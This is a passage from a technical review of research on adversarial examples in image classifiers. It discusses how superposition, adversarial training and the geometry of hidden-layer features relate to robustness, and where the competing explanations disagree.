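With normally distributed inputs of typical length 1, an L2 budget of 0.1, and a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the model's weights and the true ones, the formula gives a 34% probability that an input with 100 dimensions has an adversarial example. The probability rises to 98% for inputs with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. A modest error in the direction of the weights, which limited training data can cause, is therefore enough to make adversarial examples common when inputs have many dimensions.

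The four-class example fits the same description. To decide between classes 1 and 2, the compressed network weights the evidence by (1, −1, −1, 1), while the correct weights are (1, −1, 0, 0). The attacker exploits this difference, and superposition is one possible source of it.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If interference causes vulnerability, we might expect making a network more robust to reduce its superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often the features were active, because networks store more features when few are active at once.

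Vulnerability increased with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in a detailed comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Many adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others, which fits Stevinson and colleagues' derivation.

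The features in a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure of superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the activations of robust networks vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct.

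In the last stage of ResNet-18, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, as expected if the attack works by activating many interfering features. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The autoencoders were trained on ordinary activations, so the large count under PGD might also mean that they describe unusual activations poorly.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this result to Ilyas and colleagues' account. He argues that adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. He gave the same kind of toy network 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak features (multiplied by 0.2) that he called non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. With the sparsest data, ordinary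 training dropped none.

His set-up made this outcome almost inevitable. The attack's budget was 10% of the average input length, which in the sparsest data is about five times the full strength of a weak feature. The attacker can therefore erase or fake any weak feature, and a network loses little by ignoring weak features because they contribute little to the reconstruction. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes is possible, but it doesn't show that non-robust features in photographs behave this way.

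Larger networks don't always follow the pattern. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features a layer uses from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the number of *effective features* is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

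Adversarial training increased the number of effective features when tasks were easy or networks were wide, up to twofold in tasks with two classes. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it has to give up features. The ImageNet result of Gorton and Lewis could belong to the second case, since a task with 1,000 classes is demanding. The feature count depends on how well the autoencoder works, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. Even so, a network that becomes more robust while its superposition increases contradicts the simple version of the theory. It is consistent with the version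 in which the arrangement of features matters, because a layer may hold more features and still keep them away from the directions that determine the output.

### Shaping the hidden layers directly

Adversarial training changes the features only as a side effect. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train the arrangement itself, one layer at a time. At each layer they minimise

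| d_F / d_B − α | + β × (classification loss)

Here d_F measures the squared distances between the features of pictures from different classes, d_B measures those within a class, and α is the desired ratio, slightly above 1. The classification loss comes from a random, fixed linear readout that is used only while the layer is being trained.

Networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units reached about the same accuracy as ordinarily trained networks on handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They lost accuracy more slowly under fast gradient sign method attacks and random noise, especially when the readout used a deeper layer. This suggests the arrangement of features affects robustness even without adversarial training.

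These tests are too weak to establish how large the effect is. The units in these networks have a nearly flat response to large inputs, which can cause gradient masking. The comparison also combines the change in arrangement with a switch to layer-by-layer training. A better test would use PGD and attacks that don't use gradients, and would include a control trained layer by layer without the distance term.

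### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts can all be partly right. For example, a brittle cue in the data might also be one that a network stores in a crowded part of its feature space. But the accounts lead to different predictions for several experiments.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's non-robustness to how it appears in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and non-robust in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's output. Comparing networks trained on the same photographs but with differently arranged features would distinguish the two views. Attacks should transfer wherever both networks have learned the same non-robust features if those features are the cause, but should often fail to transfer if the cause is interference between overlapping directions.

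Existing networks may be suitable for testing whether interference in the last layer helps adversarial examples transfer. Stevinson and colleagues found that transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes in much the same way each time, with cats near dogs. A transformer pretrained on millions of other images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 spaced the classes almost evenly, in an order that varied from run to run. Last-layer interference should therefore contribute less to transfer between the fine-tuned networks, but the paper measures transfer only in the artificial task.

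The experiment with relabelled pictures supports Ilyas and colleagues, since a network could not learn about real cats from perturbations that contain no information about cats. Gorton and Lewis reply that perturbations made of interfering features would also contain useful information, because the features themselves are useful. Their reply seems to imply that a new network should learn less from the perturbations when it arranges its features differently from the network the attacker used.

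If non-robust features cause adversarial examples, adversarial training should remove them, whereas under feature purification, the main features should survive in a cleaner form. Counting effective features can't distinguish between these predictions, because a network could lose non-robust features and add others. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one sparse autoencoder on an ordinary and an adversarially trained network together, which would show which features adversarial training removed, changed or added.

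The accounts also differ on where adversarial examples lie. Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit interference to push pictures outside the range of natural ones, because natural pictures don't activate features in such combinations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist within that range. It proposes that the set of inputs a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions, which would produce adversarial examples both inside and outside the range. Interference may account for many of those outside, but the ones inside probably need another explanation.
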